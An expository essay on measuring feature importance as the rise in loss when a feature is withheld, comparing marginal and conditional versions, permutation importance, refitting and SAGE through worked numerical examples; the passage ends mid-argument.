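# Feature importance as the rise in loss when a feature is unknown: the marginal and conditional versions

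## Background: prediction models, loss and the problem of a missing input

Feature importance measures how much an input matters to a prediction model. Researchers use it to inspect a particular trained model or to learn about the population behind the data. For example, a doctor with a model that predicts a disease from several blood markers may want to know which markers the model relies on, or which ones carry any information about the disease. One way to measure importance is to withhold an input and record how much worse the model's predictions become. Defining what it means to withhold an input is harder than defining "worse", which is fairly easy.

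### Models, losses and risks

A prediction model is a function that takes the values of several features (input variables such as age or income) and returns a prediction of an outcome, either a number or a probability. During training, an algorithm searches a large class of functions for one that fits past cases with known outcomes. Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024) give a typical example in *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*. They use 731 daily records from a bicycle rental scheme to predict the number of rentals from 12 features, such as temperature, season and humidity. Their model is a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, each grown on a different random sample of the data. The function is fixed after training, and importance scores describe either that function or the relation it approximates between the features and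 the outcome in the population.

A loss is the penalty for one wrong prediction. The usual loss for numerical outcomes is squared error. For example, an invented model predicts the kilocalories a person burns in a day at rest as 10 × weight in kilograms + 5 × height in centimetres. It predicts 1,850 for someone who weighs 90 kg and is 190 cm tall. If that person burns 1,870, the error is 20 and the loss is 20² = 400. Doubling the error would quadruple the loss.

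When a model predicts probabilities, the usual loss is cross entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. If a model gives rain an 80% chance and it rains, the loss is −ln 0.8, about 0.22. If it stays dry, the loss is −ln 0.2, about 1.61. The loss grows without limit as the probability given to the actual outcome approaches zero.

Risk is the average of the loss over the population. If it rains on exactly 80% of the days with an 80% forecast, the risk on those days is 0.8 × 0.22 + 0.2 × 1.61, or about 0.50. Analysts can't observe a whole population, so they estimate risk on cases that they kept out of training. The rental model of Ewald and colleagues had a root mean squared error of 623 rentals on such cases, which corresponds to a risk of about 388,000 in squared units. This is about a tenth of the risk of predicting the average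 number of rentals every day.

The optimal model is the one with the lowest possible risk given all the features. Even this model usually has some risk, because the features do not fully determine the outcome. Under squared error, it predicts the average outcome among cases with the same feature values, and under cross entropy, the true probability of each outcome among those cases.

### Scores for one prediction and scores for a population

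A feature attribution gives each feature a number for its contribution to some quantity, which may be the model's output or its loss. The two choices can give very different results. Suppose the average weight in the population is 70 kg, and the invented model predicts that a person 190 cm tall with that weight burns 1,650 kilocalories. Using the person's true weight of 90 kg raises the prediction to 1,850, so an output-based attribution gives weight +200 regardless of how much the person actually burns. The same change in the prediction reduces the squared error from 48,400 to 400 if the person burns 1,870 kilocalories, but increases it from 100 to 44,100 if the person burns 1,640.

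Scores also differ in how many cases they cover. A single-case score (often called "local") explains one prediction, such as the one behind a refused loan. A population score ("global") covers all the cases. In *Random Forests* (2001), Leo Breiman computed population scores for a model that predicted the party of 435 members of Congress from their votes on 16 issues. When he shuffled the votes on one issue across members, the error rate tripled. A model trained only on that issue did about as well as the model with all 16.

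A population score can hide much variation between cases. *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression* (Lei, G'Sell and colleagues, 2016) defines importance both for single cases and for the population. One of its simulations used 1,000 cases with six features, and the first feature affected the outcome only when its value was negative. The single-case intervals for the rise in error without that feature lay above zero in places where it had a marked effect. An average over all 1,000 cases would combine the half in which the feature matters with the half in which it has no effect.

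In the kilocalorie model, the output-based scores for weight average to zero because people above 70 kg get positive scores and people below it get negative ones. Analysts therefore average the absolute values of the scores. This gives a usable ranking of how strongly the features move the predictions, but a feature that moves them far in the wrong direction still ranks high. Loss-based scores can be averaged with their signs intact, because the sign shows whether the feature helped.

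### Correlation and conditional distributions

Tall people tend to be heavier. Correlation measures this kind of tendency on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no straight-line relation and 1 means a perfect rising line. In an invented population where height and weight both follow bell curves, the correlation between them is 0.6. The average height is 170 cm (standard deviation 10 cm), and the average weight is 70 kg (standard deviation 12.5 kg).

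The marginal distribution of weight is its distribution over everybody, ignoring height. The conditional distribution of weight given a height of 190 cm covers only people of that height. With the figures above, the conditional distribution has an average of 85 kg and a standard deviation of 10 kg, so its average is higher and its spread somewhat smaller than in the marginal distribution. The difference is largest at extreme weights. About one person in nine weighs less than 55 kg, but only about one in 740 does among people 190 cm tall. A procedure that pairs heights and weights at random will produce tall, very light people far more often than they occur in the population. A combination that never occurs in the population is an unrealistic input, and the algorithm had no training examples from which to learn what to predict for it.

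The conditional distribution of the outcome also matters, because how much a feature tells us about the outcome depends on what else we know. *Conditional variable importance for random forests* (Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues, 2008) describes a medical example. Hospitals with more complications after surgery also have higher mortality, so the complication rate helps predict deaths when nothing else is known about a hospital. But hospitals that treat many serious cases have more complications and more deaths. Among patients with similar severity of illness the correlation disappears, so the complication rate adds little or nothing once we know how ill a hospital's patients are.

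Breiman found the same thing in a diabetes dataset. Shuffling made the second variable look most important by far, followed by the eighth and the sixth. A forest trained on the second variable alone had an error rate of 29.7%, against 23.1% with all the variables. Adding the eighth lowered the error only to 29.4%, while adding the sixth lowered it to 26.4%. Breiman explained that the eighth variable carries some of the same information as the second. So a high score under shuffling did not mean that a variable would much improve a model that already had the second one.

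### A function needs a value in every slot

The kilocalorie rule multiplies weight by 10, so it can't make a prediction when weight is unknown. Nearly all trained models likewise need a complete set of inputs, so "the prediction without weight" has no meaning until someone chooses a rule for filling in the missing value. The choice of rule can change the answer by a large factor. Below are four ways to fill in the weight for the person who is 190 cm tall, weighs 90 kg and burns 1,870 kilocalories.

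| What fills the weight slot | Prediction | Squared error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The true value, 90 kg | 1,850 | 400 |
| Zero | 950 | 846,400 |
| Weights drawn from the whole population, predictions averaged | 1,650 | 48,400 |
| Weights drawn from people 190 cm tall, predictions averaged | 1,800 | 4,900 |

Zero is an unrealistic replacement, since nobody weighs zero. The last two rows are harder to choose between. Not knowing this person's weight raises the squared error by 48,000 if we draw replacement weights from the whole population, and by 4,500 if we draw them from people of the same height. Both figures are correct, but the second is smaller because the known height already narrows down the weight considerably. The first figure uses the marginal version of feature importance, which draws withheld values from their own distribution and ignores the known features, while the second uses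 the conditional version, which draws them from their distribution given the known features.

Researchers who use either version accept that some rule for handling a missing input is unavoidable. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum favour the marginal version. In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019), they write that asking how far an input is responsible for an output makes sense only after one specifies what the input should have been instead. In *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (2020), Covert, Lundberg and Lee define their score with the conditional version and describe the rule as a convention for evaluating a model without some of its features.

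Refitting avoids filling the slot by training a second model without the feature and comparing the two models' risks. But the second model is a different function, and it may rely on height far more than the first did to make up for the missing weight. In that case, the comparison reflects what predictions the data can support more than how the first model works.

These choices change results on real data. Ewald and colleagues scored the features of the bicycle model twice, once by shuffling and once by refitting. Temperature, season, humidity and days since the records began were among the top six both times, but in a different order. Practitioners have had little guidance when methods rank features differently. Ewald and colleagues cite a study by Krishna and others in which people from industry and science chose between explanation methods largely on superficial grounds, such as the year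 of publication or whether the output matched what they already believed.

### How the methods and the dispute developed

Breiman introduced permutation importance in 2001 to help interpret random forests. The method shuffles one feature's values across cases, runs the cases through the unchanged model and records the rise in the error rate. In 2008 Strobl and colleagues proposed conditional permutation, which shuffles a feature only among cases that are similar in the features correlated with it. Lei and colleagues released leave-one-covariate-out, a refitting method, as a preprint in 2016 and published it in a journal in 2018. In 2020 Covert and colleagues introduced SAGE (Shapley additive global importance), which withholds features in many combinations and divides the total reduction in risk among the features.

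The question of what should replace a missing input is therefore older than its current slogans. Strobl and colleagues argued that plain shuffling exaggerates the importance of correlated features. But a 2014 letter to the editor, *On the term ‘interaction’ and related phrases in the literature on random forests*, called high scores for merely correlated variables "not outright wrong", because there are different concepts of importance.

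The sharper dispute, in 2019 and 2020, was about attributing a model's output in a single case to its features. Lundberg and Lee had published SHAP, a method and software package for doing this, in 2017. They defined it with the conditional distribution, which is hard to compute, and used the marginal distribution as an approximation. Other researchers tried to improve the approximation. Janzing and colleagues replied that the marginal version was the right quantity to compute, and that the improvements made the attributions worse. Frye and others objected that the marginal version evaluates the model on impossible data points.

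Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice between the marginal and conditional versions depends on the application. They call the marginal version true to the model because it reflects what the trained function responds to, and the conditional version true to the data because it reflects the correlations among features in the population. They supported this with a study of loan applications and one of gene expression, both of which scored features by their effect on the model's output. Whether the argument also holds for scores based on loss needs separate treatment. The choice also arises for SAGE, which is based on loss. Covert and colleagues define it with the conditional distribution but sample from the marginal one to make it computable.

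*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still calls the choice between the marginal and conditional versions a source of controversy. Software has begun to offer both. *xplainfi* (Burk, Ewald and colleagues, 2026) presents an R package that includes refitting, permutation importance with and without conditioning, and SAGE in marginal and conditional forms.

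## The argument for measuring importance by lost accuracy

Permutation importance, refitting and SAGE deal with a missing feature in different ways, but they all score it by how much the loss rises. The argument for scoring features this way is short:

1. A feature helps a predictor by reducing the error of the predictions.
2. Its worth to the predictor is therefore the error it prevents.
3. The error it prevents is the risk without the feature's value minus the risk with it.
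4. So a feature's importance is the expected rise in loss when its value is unknown.

In the paper that introduced SAGE, Covert and colleagues summarize this view by describing important features as "those whose absence degrades f's performance", where f is the trained model. They present it as one of several possible views of importance. Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025), in *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*, report a consensus that importance should at least be related to predictive power. That claim is weaker than the conclusion above, which equates importance with predictive power.

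Comparing risk with and without a feature has a precedent in John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which compares two situations that are alike in all but one respect and attributes any difference in the result to that respect. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, find this reasoning behind 26 explanation methods, from SHAP to permutation importance. The method suits trained models well because an analyst can run the same model on the same cases twice. But the feature's absence is not quite the only difference between the two runs, since something has to replace the missing feature.

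### Importance as the value of information

Decision theorists value information in the same way. In *Information Value Theory* (1966), Ronald Howard asked how much a construction company should pay to learn its rivals' lowest bid before bidding for a contract. In an invented example, with figures in thousands of dollars, the work costs the company 500, the lowest rival bid is equally likely to be 800 or 1,000, and the lowest bid wins. Without the information, the company does best to bid just under 800, for a guaranteed profit of about 300. A bid just under 1,000 would earn 500 if it won, but it would win only half the time, for an average of 250. If the company knows the rival bid, it can bid just below it and earn 300 half the time and 500 the other half. That averages 400, which is 100 more than it would earn without the information, so the information is worth 100.

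The same reasoning applies to feature importance, with a prediction in place of the bid and a loss in place of the profit. A feature's value is then the lowest risk achievable without it minus the lowest risk achievable with it. Covert and colleagues call this predictive power "universal" because it depends on the population and the loss but not on any particular model. Under cross entropy, the universal predictive power of a set of features equals their mutual information with the outcome, which is how much learning the features reduces uncertainty about the outcome, on average.

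This value is never negative. A company that knows the rival bid can still bid as if it didn't. Likewise, someone who has a feature can still use any prediction rule that works without it, so the best rule with the feature can't be worse than the best rule without it. This holds only on average. Suppose a forecaster learns that a front is approaching and raises the chance of rain from 50% to 80%. If the day stays dry, the loss is 1.61 instead of 0.69. But if 80% is the true chance, the average loss falls from 0.69 to 0.50.

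A trained model cannot ignore a feature its function uses without a change to that function. If the function adds the feature's value to every prediction, it does so even where this makes the prediction worse. So a feature's importance to a fixed, imperfect model can be negative.

For an optimal model, leave-one-out importance can't be negative, however the missing feature is filled in, because no rule that uses fewer features has a lower risk than the optimal model. The same guarantee for SAGE requires the restricted model to be the best possible rule for whichever features are known, because SAGE also compares incomplete sets of features with each other. Covert and colleagues prove that the conditional version meets this stronger condition when the full model is optimal and the loss is squared error or cross entropy.

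### Moving the prediction and improving it

Output-based attribution can't distinguish a helpful feature from a harmful one. Suppose X1 and X2 are independent features, each normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The outcome is exactly X1, but the trained model predicts x1 + x2. This could happen if X2 happened to correlate with the outcome in a small training set.

Both features move the output equally. Each shifts the prediction away from its average by the feature's own value, and the average absolute size of that shift is about 0.80 for both. The effects on squared error are very different:

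| What the model knows | Prediction | Risk | Change in risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both features | x1 + x2 | 1 | |
| X2 only, with X1 at its mean | x2 | 2 | +1 |
| X1 only, with X2 at its mean | x1 | 0 | −1 |

With both features known, the error is x2, and its average square is 1. Withholding X1 leaves an error of x1 − x2, whose average square is 2. Withholding X2 makes every prediction correct. So the importance of X1 is 1 and the importance of X2 is −1. These sum to 0, which is consistent with the full model doing no better than predicting 0 for everyone. The marginal and conditional versions agree here because the features are independent. The result for X2 depends on replacing it with its mean, since shuffled values of X2 would do as much harm as the real ones.

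The same calculation works when X2 carries real information. Let the outcome be x1 + c·x2 and the prediction x1 + b·x2. The risk is (c − b)² when X2 is known and c² when it is missing, so the importance of X2 is c² − (c − b)². Here c² is what X2 would be worth to the optimal model, and (c − b)² is the penalty for giving it the wrong weight. With a true weight of 1, the scores are:

| Weight the model gives X2 | Output-based score | Loss-based importance |
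| --- | --- | --- |
| −1 | 0.80 | −3 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.60 | 0 |
| 3 | 2.39 | −3 |

As the weight on X2 increases, the output-based score keeps growing, while the loss-based score peaks at the correct weight and then falls. A model that gives X2 twice the correct weight gains no accuracy from it, although X2 moves the predictions twice as far as it should. Weights of 1 and −1 have the same output-based score, but a weight of 1 removes all the error, while −1 quadruples it.

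How much this matters in practice depends on how well the model predicts. Hentschel (2026), in *Feature Importance for Model Fit*, compared SHAP with his own loss-based method, which moves all the inputs together from a baseline, such as their averages, to their actual values and adds up how much each feature changes the loss along the way. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.85 for a model of 2,930 house sales and, on cases kept out of training, 0.86 for a model that classified adults by income. Hentschel then randomly flipped some of the recorded outcomes in those cases without changing the model. The correlation fell by about half when he flipped 9% of the outcomes, and to zero when he flipped 17%.

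SHAP doesn't use outcomes, so its ranking could not have changed. The whole drop came from changes in the loss-based scores, and some drop was inevitable. The experiment shows how fast the change happens, though only for one logistic regression on one dataset. It gives some support to the common habit of reading a SHAP ranking as a list of what makes a model accurate. That reading is roughly right when the model predicts well, which an analyst can only know by checking the loss.

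### Reading a negative score

Negative scores are useful for monitoring a model after training. Covert and colleagues trained a model on 36,169 records of a Portuguese bank's marketing calls, then damaged one feature at a time in the test data. In one test set they increased every month by one, and in others they recorded call length in seconds or hours instead of minutes. Accuracy fell each time. The month's SAGE value dropped far below its value on undamaged data, and the value for call length also made the damage apparent. They already knew where the damage was, so this is more a demonstration than a test, but the logic is sound, because a drop in accuracy shows that something has gone wrong and the loss-based scores help locate it.

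A feature with a negative score may still be worth keeping. In the first example above, X2 should be dropped because it has nothing to do with the outcome. But in the last row of the second table, X2 is informative, and the model gives it three times the correct weight. Its importance is −3, and fixing it at its mean would cut the risk from 4 to 1. Correcting the weight would cut the risk to 0, so dropping X2 for good would throw away information. Hentschel gives a related warning about his own scores, which divide up the performance of one fitted model. Changing one feature typically changes the contributions of all the others, so a negative contribution does not imply that removing the feature would help.

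Some negative scores are noise, because a feature with a true importance close to zero will often get a slightly negative estimate from a finite sample. Covert and colleagues scored the 784 pixels in images of handwritten digits for a neural network that recognises them. Shuffling pixels, or replacing them with their averages, gave negative scores to many pixels in the central region, where most methods found high importance. The researchers treated these scores as noisy. An analyst should therefore check the uncertainty of a negative score before looking for a cause.

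### Objections to the premises

**The score depends on the loss.** Suppose a machine has a switch that is on half the time. When it is off, the outcome is always 0. When it is on, the outcome is +10 or −10 with equal probability. Under squared error, the best prediction is 0 in both positions, so the switch has no importance. With cross entropy, the model predicts probabilities for the three outcomes instead. The lowest possible risk is then about 0.35 with the switch's position as an input and 1.04 without it, so the importance is 0.69. Ewald and colleagues make the same point with an outcome whose average depends on one feature and whose spread depends on another. A model that doesn't use the second feature can still be optimal under squared error.

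This objection shows that a feature can score zero and still be related to the outcome. It doesn't weaken the argument much, because "error" has no size until someone decides how to penalize errors. Howard's company would also pay a different amount to learn the rival bid if it cared about market share instead of profit. But an importance score is incomplete without the name of the loss, and analysts should choose the loss to suit their purpose rather than accept a default.

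**Loss-based scores need outcomes.** A lender waits years to find out whether a borrower repays, and never finds out for the applicants it turned away. We can instead replace the outcome with the model's own full prediction and measure how far the restricted model departs from it. *Explaining by Removing*, by Covert and colleagues, lists one such method, Shapley effects, in its table of methods. In the example with the harmful feature, withholding either X1 or X2 raises the average squared departure from 0 to 1, so the two features come out equal, as they do under output-based attribution.

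The SAGE paper proves that, under squared error, this substitute gives the same scores as the real outcomes only if the model predicts the true average outcome for every combination of features. An analyst without outcomes can't check that. The method also depends on outcomes being recorded correctly. If Hentschel's flipped outcomes had been clerical mistakes, the loss-based ranking would have changed even though the model and the people in the data had not. Both problems limit where the method applies, but they affect any claim about accuracy, so they give no reason to think that importance is something other than lost accuracy.

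**A redundant feature can score near zero.** If two features carry the same information, an optimal model loses no accuracy when either one is missing, so both get a leave-one-out importance of zero even if together they are essential. Some researchers regard this as a distortion, but Reyero Lobo and colleagues build it into their definition, which requires a score of zero exactly when a feature adds no information about the outcome beyond what all the other features provide. Their example is a model of house prices, in which the number of rooms and the surface area overlap. Discounting both makes sense for measuring what each feature uniquely contributes, but not for finding which features are useful predictors.

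I think the argument is fine, but "a feature's value is unknown" is ambiguous because the four steps don't specify which other features are known. Leave-one-out importance assumes that all the others are known, which suits a doctor deciding whether to stop ordering a blood test. People with other questions can average over many sets of known features, as SAGE does.

**Some people care about what moved the output.** Someone contesting a decision, such as a refused loan, may not care what makes the model accurate on average. In the harmful-feature example, the model predicts −2 for a person with x1 = 0 and x2 = −2. The true outcome is 0, and the whole shortfall comes from X2. An output-based attribution gives X2 a score of −2, which explains why the prediction was low. The population importance of −1 doesn't explain this, because X2 raises the predictions of as many people as it lowers.

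A single-case loss score does somewhat better. Withholding X2 cuts this person's squared error from 4 to 0, which supports a complaint that the low prediction was a mistake. But the person needs the true outcome to compute the score, and the score would be the same if X2 had pushed the prediction too high by the same amount. So the argument for loss applies to questions about what makes predictions good, while output-based scores remain the right ones for explaining why a particular prediction came out as it did.

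**The comparison needs a rule for the missing value.** Hentschel accepts that importance is a contribution to accuracy but objects to measuring it by removal. He argues that SAGE evaluates how a model would perform if features were unavailable, while the question is how the features contributed to the accuracy the model achieved. His alternative doesn't remove features, but someone still has to choose a baseline value for the inputs to start from. He notes that this baseline need not be a combination of inputs that could occur. With a baseline of zero, his method gives 1 for X1 and −1 for X2 in the harmful-feature example, the same values as withholding the features.

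The other objections concern only the argument's scope, but the third step yields no number until someone answers this one. Howard's company has a best bid for when it lacks the information, so "without the information" has a clear meaning there, but a trained model has no equivalent prediction for when a feature is unknown.

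## Ways to withhold a feature from a trained model

When some features are withheld, a restricted model makes the prediction. Let f be the trained model, S the set of known features and x_S their values in one case. The restricted model f_S predicts from x_S alone. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert and colleagues require that the prediction of f_S not depend on the withheld values, and that it match the prediction of f when every feature is known.

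Some well-known methods fail the first requirement. LIME, which explains a single prediction by fitting a simple model around it, withholds a categorical feature by drawing a value other than the true one. If the feature is a yes-or-no answer, the replacement is always the opposite answer, which reveals the original. Blurring part of a photograph has a similar problem, because a large object such as a mountain stays visible.

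### Averaging over the missing values

The conditional version averages the model's predictions over the cases that share the known values:

f_S(x_S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

Here E means the average over the population, X is the full set of features of a randomly chosen case, and the vertical bar means "given that". The marginal version instead fixes the known features at x_S and lets the withheld ones, X_rest, vary as they do in the whole population:

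f_S(x_S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]

The marginal version takes all the withheld values from the same random case, which preserves the correlations among the withheld features and breaks only their correlations with the known ones. A third rule, the product of marginals, takes each withheld value from a different random case, so it also breaks the correlations among the withheld features. Covert and colleagues trace this rule to a method called Quantitative Input Influence.

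To see how these rules differ, suppose X1 and X2 are standard normal (bell curves with mean 0 and variance 1) with a correlation of 0.8, and the model is f = x1·x2.

| What the model knows | Conditional | Marginal | Product of marginals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither feature | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| X1 only | 0.8·x1² | 0 | 0 |

When neither feature is known, the conditional and marginal versions both average x1·x2 over real cases, which gives the correlation, 0.8. They agree in this row because there is nothing to condition on. The product of marginals takes X1 and X2 from different cases, so the values are independent and their product averages 0. Once X1 is known, the conditional version averages X2 over cases with that value of X1, which gives 0.8·x1, while the marginal version averages it over the whole population, which gives 0. The marginal version and the product of marginals differ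 only when at least two features are missing.

### Replacing the feature with a constant, or the model with another

Mean imputation fills each empty slot with the feature's average and runs the model once. For a linear model, this gives the same prediction as the marginal version, because the average of a sum of weighted features is the weighted sum of their averages. The two predictions can differ for curved functions. If f = x1² and X1 is standard normal, averaging the predictions gives 1, but the prediction at X1's average is 0.

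Zeros and other fixed defaults work the same way as mean imputation. An early Shapley value method for explaining predictions, included in the survey by Covert and colleagues, draws the withheld feature's value uniformly between its lowest and highest values. If the observed values of X1 run from −3 to 3, the average of x1² under this rule is 3. With no features known, this model's restricted prediction could therefore be 0, 1 or 3, depending on the method.

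Refitting sets f_S(x_S) = g_S(x_S), where g_S is a new model trained on the features in S. Leave-one-out importance needs one new model per feature. A method that considers every combination of 12 features needs 4,096 models, including the original and one that uses no features.

For an optimal model, the conditional version gives the same predictions as perfect refitting. Under squared error, the optimal model predicts E[Y | X = x]. Averaging those predictions over all cases that share x_S gives E[Y | X_S = x_S]. This is the best possible prediction from the known features, so a perfectly trained new model would make it too. Covert and colleagues use this reasoning in the SAGE paper to prove their guarantee for optimal models.

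### Drawing replacement values

Sampling for the marginal version is easy because an analyst can copy values from other rows of the data. The conditional version is harder because few other rows, if any, will have the same values for the known features.

In *Conditional Feature Importance revisited*, Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025) study a common way around this. The analyst trains a model to predict the withheld feature from the others, then adds to each prediction the residual (prediction error) of a different case chosen at random. In the population of heights and weights described earlier, the predicted weight for someone 190 cm tall is 85 kg. If the randomly chosen person weighs 7 kg less than predicted from their height, the replacement weight is 78 kg.

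Reyero Lobo and colleagues prove that these draws approach the correct conditional distribution as the predictions improve, provided that the residuals have the same distribution whatever values the other features take. Jointly normal features meet this condition. The condition would fail if weight varied more among tall people than among short people, and the procedure would then give tall people replacement weights that vary too little.

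Other samplers need weaker assumptions. The R package by Burk and colleagues has a fast sampler that assumes jointly normal features. It also has two tree-based samplers that can handle categories as well, one of which (adversarial random forests) takes more computation. Other methods approximate the conditional version without drawing replacements. One trains a second model to reproduce the first model's predictions from incomplete inputs. Another, for models built from decision trees, follows both branches wherever a tree splits on a withheld feature and weights them by how many cases in the data went each way.

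An analyst can also condition on only some of the other features. In *Relative Feature Importance*, König, Molnar and colleagues (2020) draw the feature's replacement values conditional on any chosen set of variables, including ones the model doesn't use. An empty set gives ordinary permutation importance, and the set of all other features gives the fully conditional version. A doctor could use an intermediate set to measure how much a blood marker adds to age and sex in predicting a disease.

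### Averaging before or after the loss

Methods that draw replacement values for a feature also differ in how they use them. For each case, SAGE averages the predictions over many draws and computes the loss of that average. Permutation importance uses one random value per case and averages the resulting losses. Repeating the shuffle and averaging the scores gives a steadier estimate, but this still averages losses rather than predictions.

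For the person who is 190 cm tall and burns 1,870 kilocalories, averaging the losses instead of averaging the predictions first raises the squared error from 4,900 to 14,900 when the replacement weights come from people of the same height. Those weights have a standard deviation of 10 kg, so the individual predictions have a standard deviation of 100 kilocalories, which adds 100² to the squared error. With weights from the whole population, the squared error rises from 48,400 to 64,025.

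For a convex loss, such as squared error or cross entropy, averaging the losses over replacement values never gives a lower importance than averaging the predictions first, as long as both use the same distribution of replacement values. A loss is convex if a straight line between two points on its curve never falls below the curve. By Jensen's inequality, the convex loss of an average prediction is at most the average of the losses. Under squared error, the gap is the variance of the predictions across draws of the replacement values, averaged over cases.

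Under cross entropy, the gap can be infinite. Ewald and colleagues consider two independent coin flips and an outcome that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. A perfect model has a loss of 0. If one flip is missing and we average the predictions, the model gives each outcome a probability of 50%, for a loss of 0.69. If we feed in a random flip instead, the model gives the true outcome a probability of zero half the time, so the average loss is infinite. Because the flips are independent, the conditional and marginal versions agree, and the difference comes entirely from whether we average before or after computing the loss.

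### Why conditional shuffling doubles the score

For an optimal model under squared error, replacing the withheld feature with one draw from its distribution given the other features yields exactly twice the importance that averaging the predictions over such draws does. Let f be the full prediction, g its average over these draws, and V the average of (f − g)², which measures how much the prediction still varies once the other features are known. Using the averaged prediction raises the expected loss by V, while using a single draw raises it by 2V.

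1. With every feature known, the error is Y − f. Because the model is optimal, this error averages zero for every combination of features.
2. If we average the predictions first, the error is Y − g = (Y − f) + (f − g). The product of the two parts averages zero, so the risk rises by the average of (f − g)², which is V.
3. If we use one random draw, with prediction f′, the error is Y − f′ = (Y − g) + (g − f′). The draw has no connection with the outcome beyond what the known features explain, so the product again averages zero. The random prediction varies around g as much as the real one does, which adds another V. The total rise is 2V.

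Of the 2V rise in loss from a single draw, one V comes from not knowing the feature and the other from using a random guess instead of averaging over the possibilities. The average of n draws has variance V/n around g, so the rise is V(1 + 1/n), which is 1.1V for ten draws. *A Principled Approach*, by Reyero Lobo and colleagues, therefore multiplies the score by n/(n + 1) to recover V.

*Disentangled Feature Importance* (Du, Roeder and Wasserman, 2025) includes a factor of one half in its definition of conditional permutation importance, while Ewald and colleagues define it without one. The choice doesn't affect the ranking of features, but without the half, a feature can look twice as important under conditional shuffling as under refitting, even when both methods are free of error.

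### The running example

From here on, the main example has two standard normal features, X1 and X2, with a correlation of 0.8. The outcome is Y = X1 + independent noise, and the trained model is f = x1, which is optimal under squared error. X2 is unused because its value never changes the prediction. The table shows each feature's leave-one-out importance.

| Method | Prediction without X1 | Importance of X1 | Importance of X2 |
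| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conditional version, averaging first | 0.8·x2 | 0.36 | 0 |
| Refitting | 0.8·x2 | 0.36 | 0 |
| Marginal version, averaging first | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Conditional shuffling | 0.8·x2 + a random residual | 0.72 | 0 |
| Ordinary shuffling | A random value of X1 | 2 | 0 |

The noise adds the same amount to the risk with and without X1, so it cancels out. Among cases with the same x2, X1 averages 0.8·x2 and has a variance of 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. Predicting 0.8·x2 therefore raises the risk by 0.36. Refitting gives the same figure because 0.8·x2 is also the best prediction a new model could make from X2.

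The marginal version predicts 0, the average of X1 over everyone, so the risk rises by the variance of X1. The rise is 1 rather than 0.36 because this version doesn't use X2 to predict X1. Conditional shuffling replaces X1 with a draw that has the same mean and variance given x2. Both variances are 0.36, so the risk rises by their sum, 0.72. Ordinary shuffling replaces X1 with an unrelated value that also has a variance of 1, so the risk rises by 2.

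Ordinary shuffling also doubles the corresponding score from averaging first in this example, but not in general. If the outcome is X1·X2 plus noise and the model is f = x1·x2, with the same correlation, withholding X1 gives 2.28 under the marginal version, which averages first, and 3.28 under ordinary shuffling. The conditional scores are again 0.36 with averaging first and 0.72 without it, because the factor of two holds for any optimal model when the draws are conditional.

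### When the model is not optimal

These relations break down if the model gives X1 the wrong weight. Let the outcome again be X1 plus noise, and let the model predict b·x1, where the correct value of b is 1. The importance of X1 is then:

| Weight b | Conditional version | Refitting | Marginal version | Conditional shuffling | Ordinary shuffling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.75 | 0.36 | 1 |
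| 1 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 1 | 0.72 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | −0.64 | 0 | 1.44 | 4 |
| 3 | −1.08 | −3.64 | −3 | 2.16 | 6 |

Here too, the conditional and marginal versions, which average the predictions before computing the loss, give their highest scores at the correct weight. The two shuffling scores keep rising in proportion to the weight, because an excessive weight does as much harm with shuffled values as with real ones. In this example, a shuffling score is negative only if the weight has the wrong sign. So an analyst who wants negative scores to reveal features that a model overuses should average first.

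Refitting differs from the conditional version because the new model doesn't have the original model's errors. When b is 2, a new model trained on X2 alone predicts better than the original model does from X1, so X1 gets a score of −0.64.

The refitting column also assumes that the new model is the best possible one. In practice, both models contain training errors, which may not cancel. A feature that adds no information to the others should score zero. In *Conditional Feature Importance revisited*, Reyero Lobo and colleagues prove that its score under conditional shuffling approaches zero if either the model learns to ignore the feature or the replacement values follow the correct distribution. Refitting instead relies on both models being accurate. In a linear setting, the bias of conditional shuffling shrinks quadratically, while that of refitting shrinks only linearly. This favours conditional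 shuffling when the relations among the features are simple enough to model well.

### Why the unused feature scores zero

X2 scores zero in every row of the running example's table, even though it is strongly correlated with the outcome. The model doesn't use X2, so when X1 is known, replacing X2 can't change the prediction or the loss. König and colleagues prove this for replacement values drawn given any set of variables, and their result doesn't require an optimal model or a particular loss. A feature the model doesn't use therefore scores zero when it is the only one missing, in both the marginal and the conditional version, whether the averaging comes before or after the loss.

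Refitting gives X2 a score of zero here only because the original model is already optimal. If the model were f = x2 instead, X1 would be the unused feature. The model's risk, excluding noise, would be 0.40, the average squared difference between X1 and X2. A new model trained without X1 would predict 0.8·x2 and reduce this to 0.36. X1 would therefore score −0.04 because the new model has a better weight on X2, even though the original model didn't use X1.

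König and colleagues note that SAGE doesn't guarantee a score of zero for unused features, because it withholds several features at once. If both features in the running example are missing and X2, the unused one, then becomes known, the marginal version's prediction stays at 0, but the conditional version's changes from 0 to 0.8·x2. The change improves the prediction because X2 carries information about X1.

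## The case for the conditional version

In the running example, withholding X1 raises the risk by 0.36 under the conditional version and by 1 under the marginal version. The argument for the smaller figure starts from the position of a predictor who lacks one value:

1. Importance is the rise in loss when a feature's value is unknown.
2. A predictor who doesn't know one value still knows the others.
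3. If the features are correlated, the known values reveal something about the missing one.
4. A predictor who ignores this makes extra errors, which come from wasting known information and not from lacking the missing value.
5. So importance should compare the full prediction with one that uses everything the known features reveal about the missing value.

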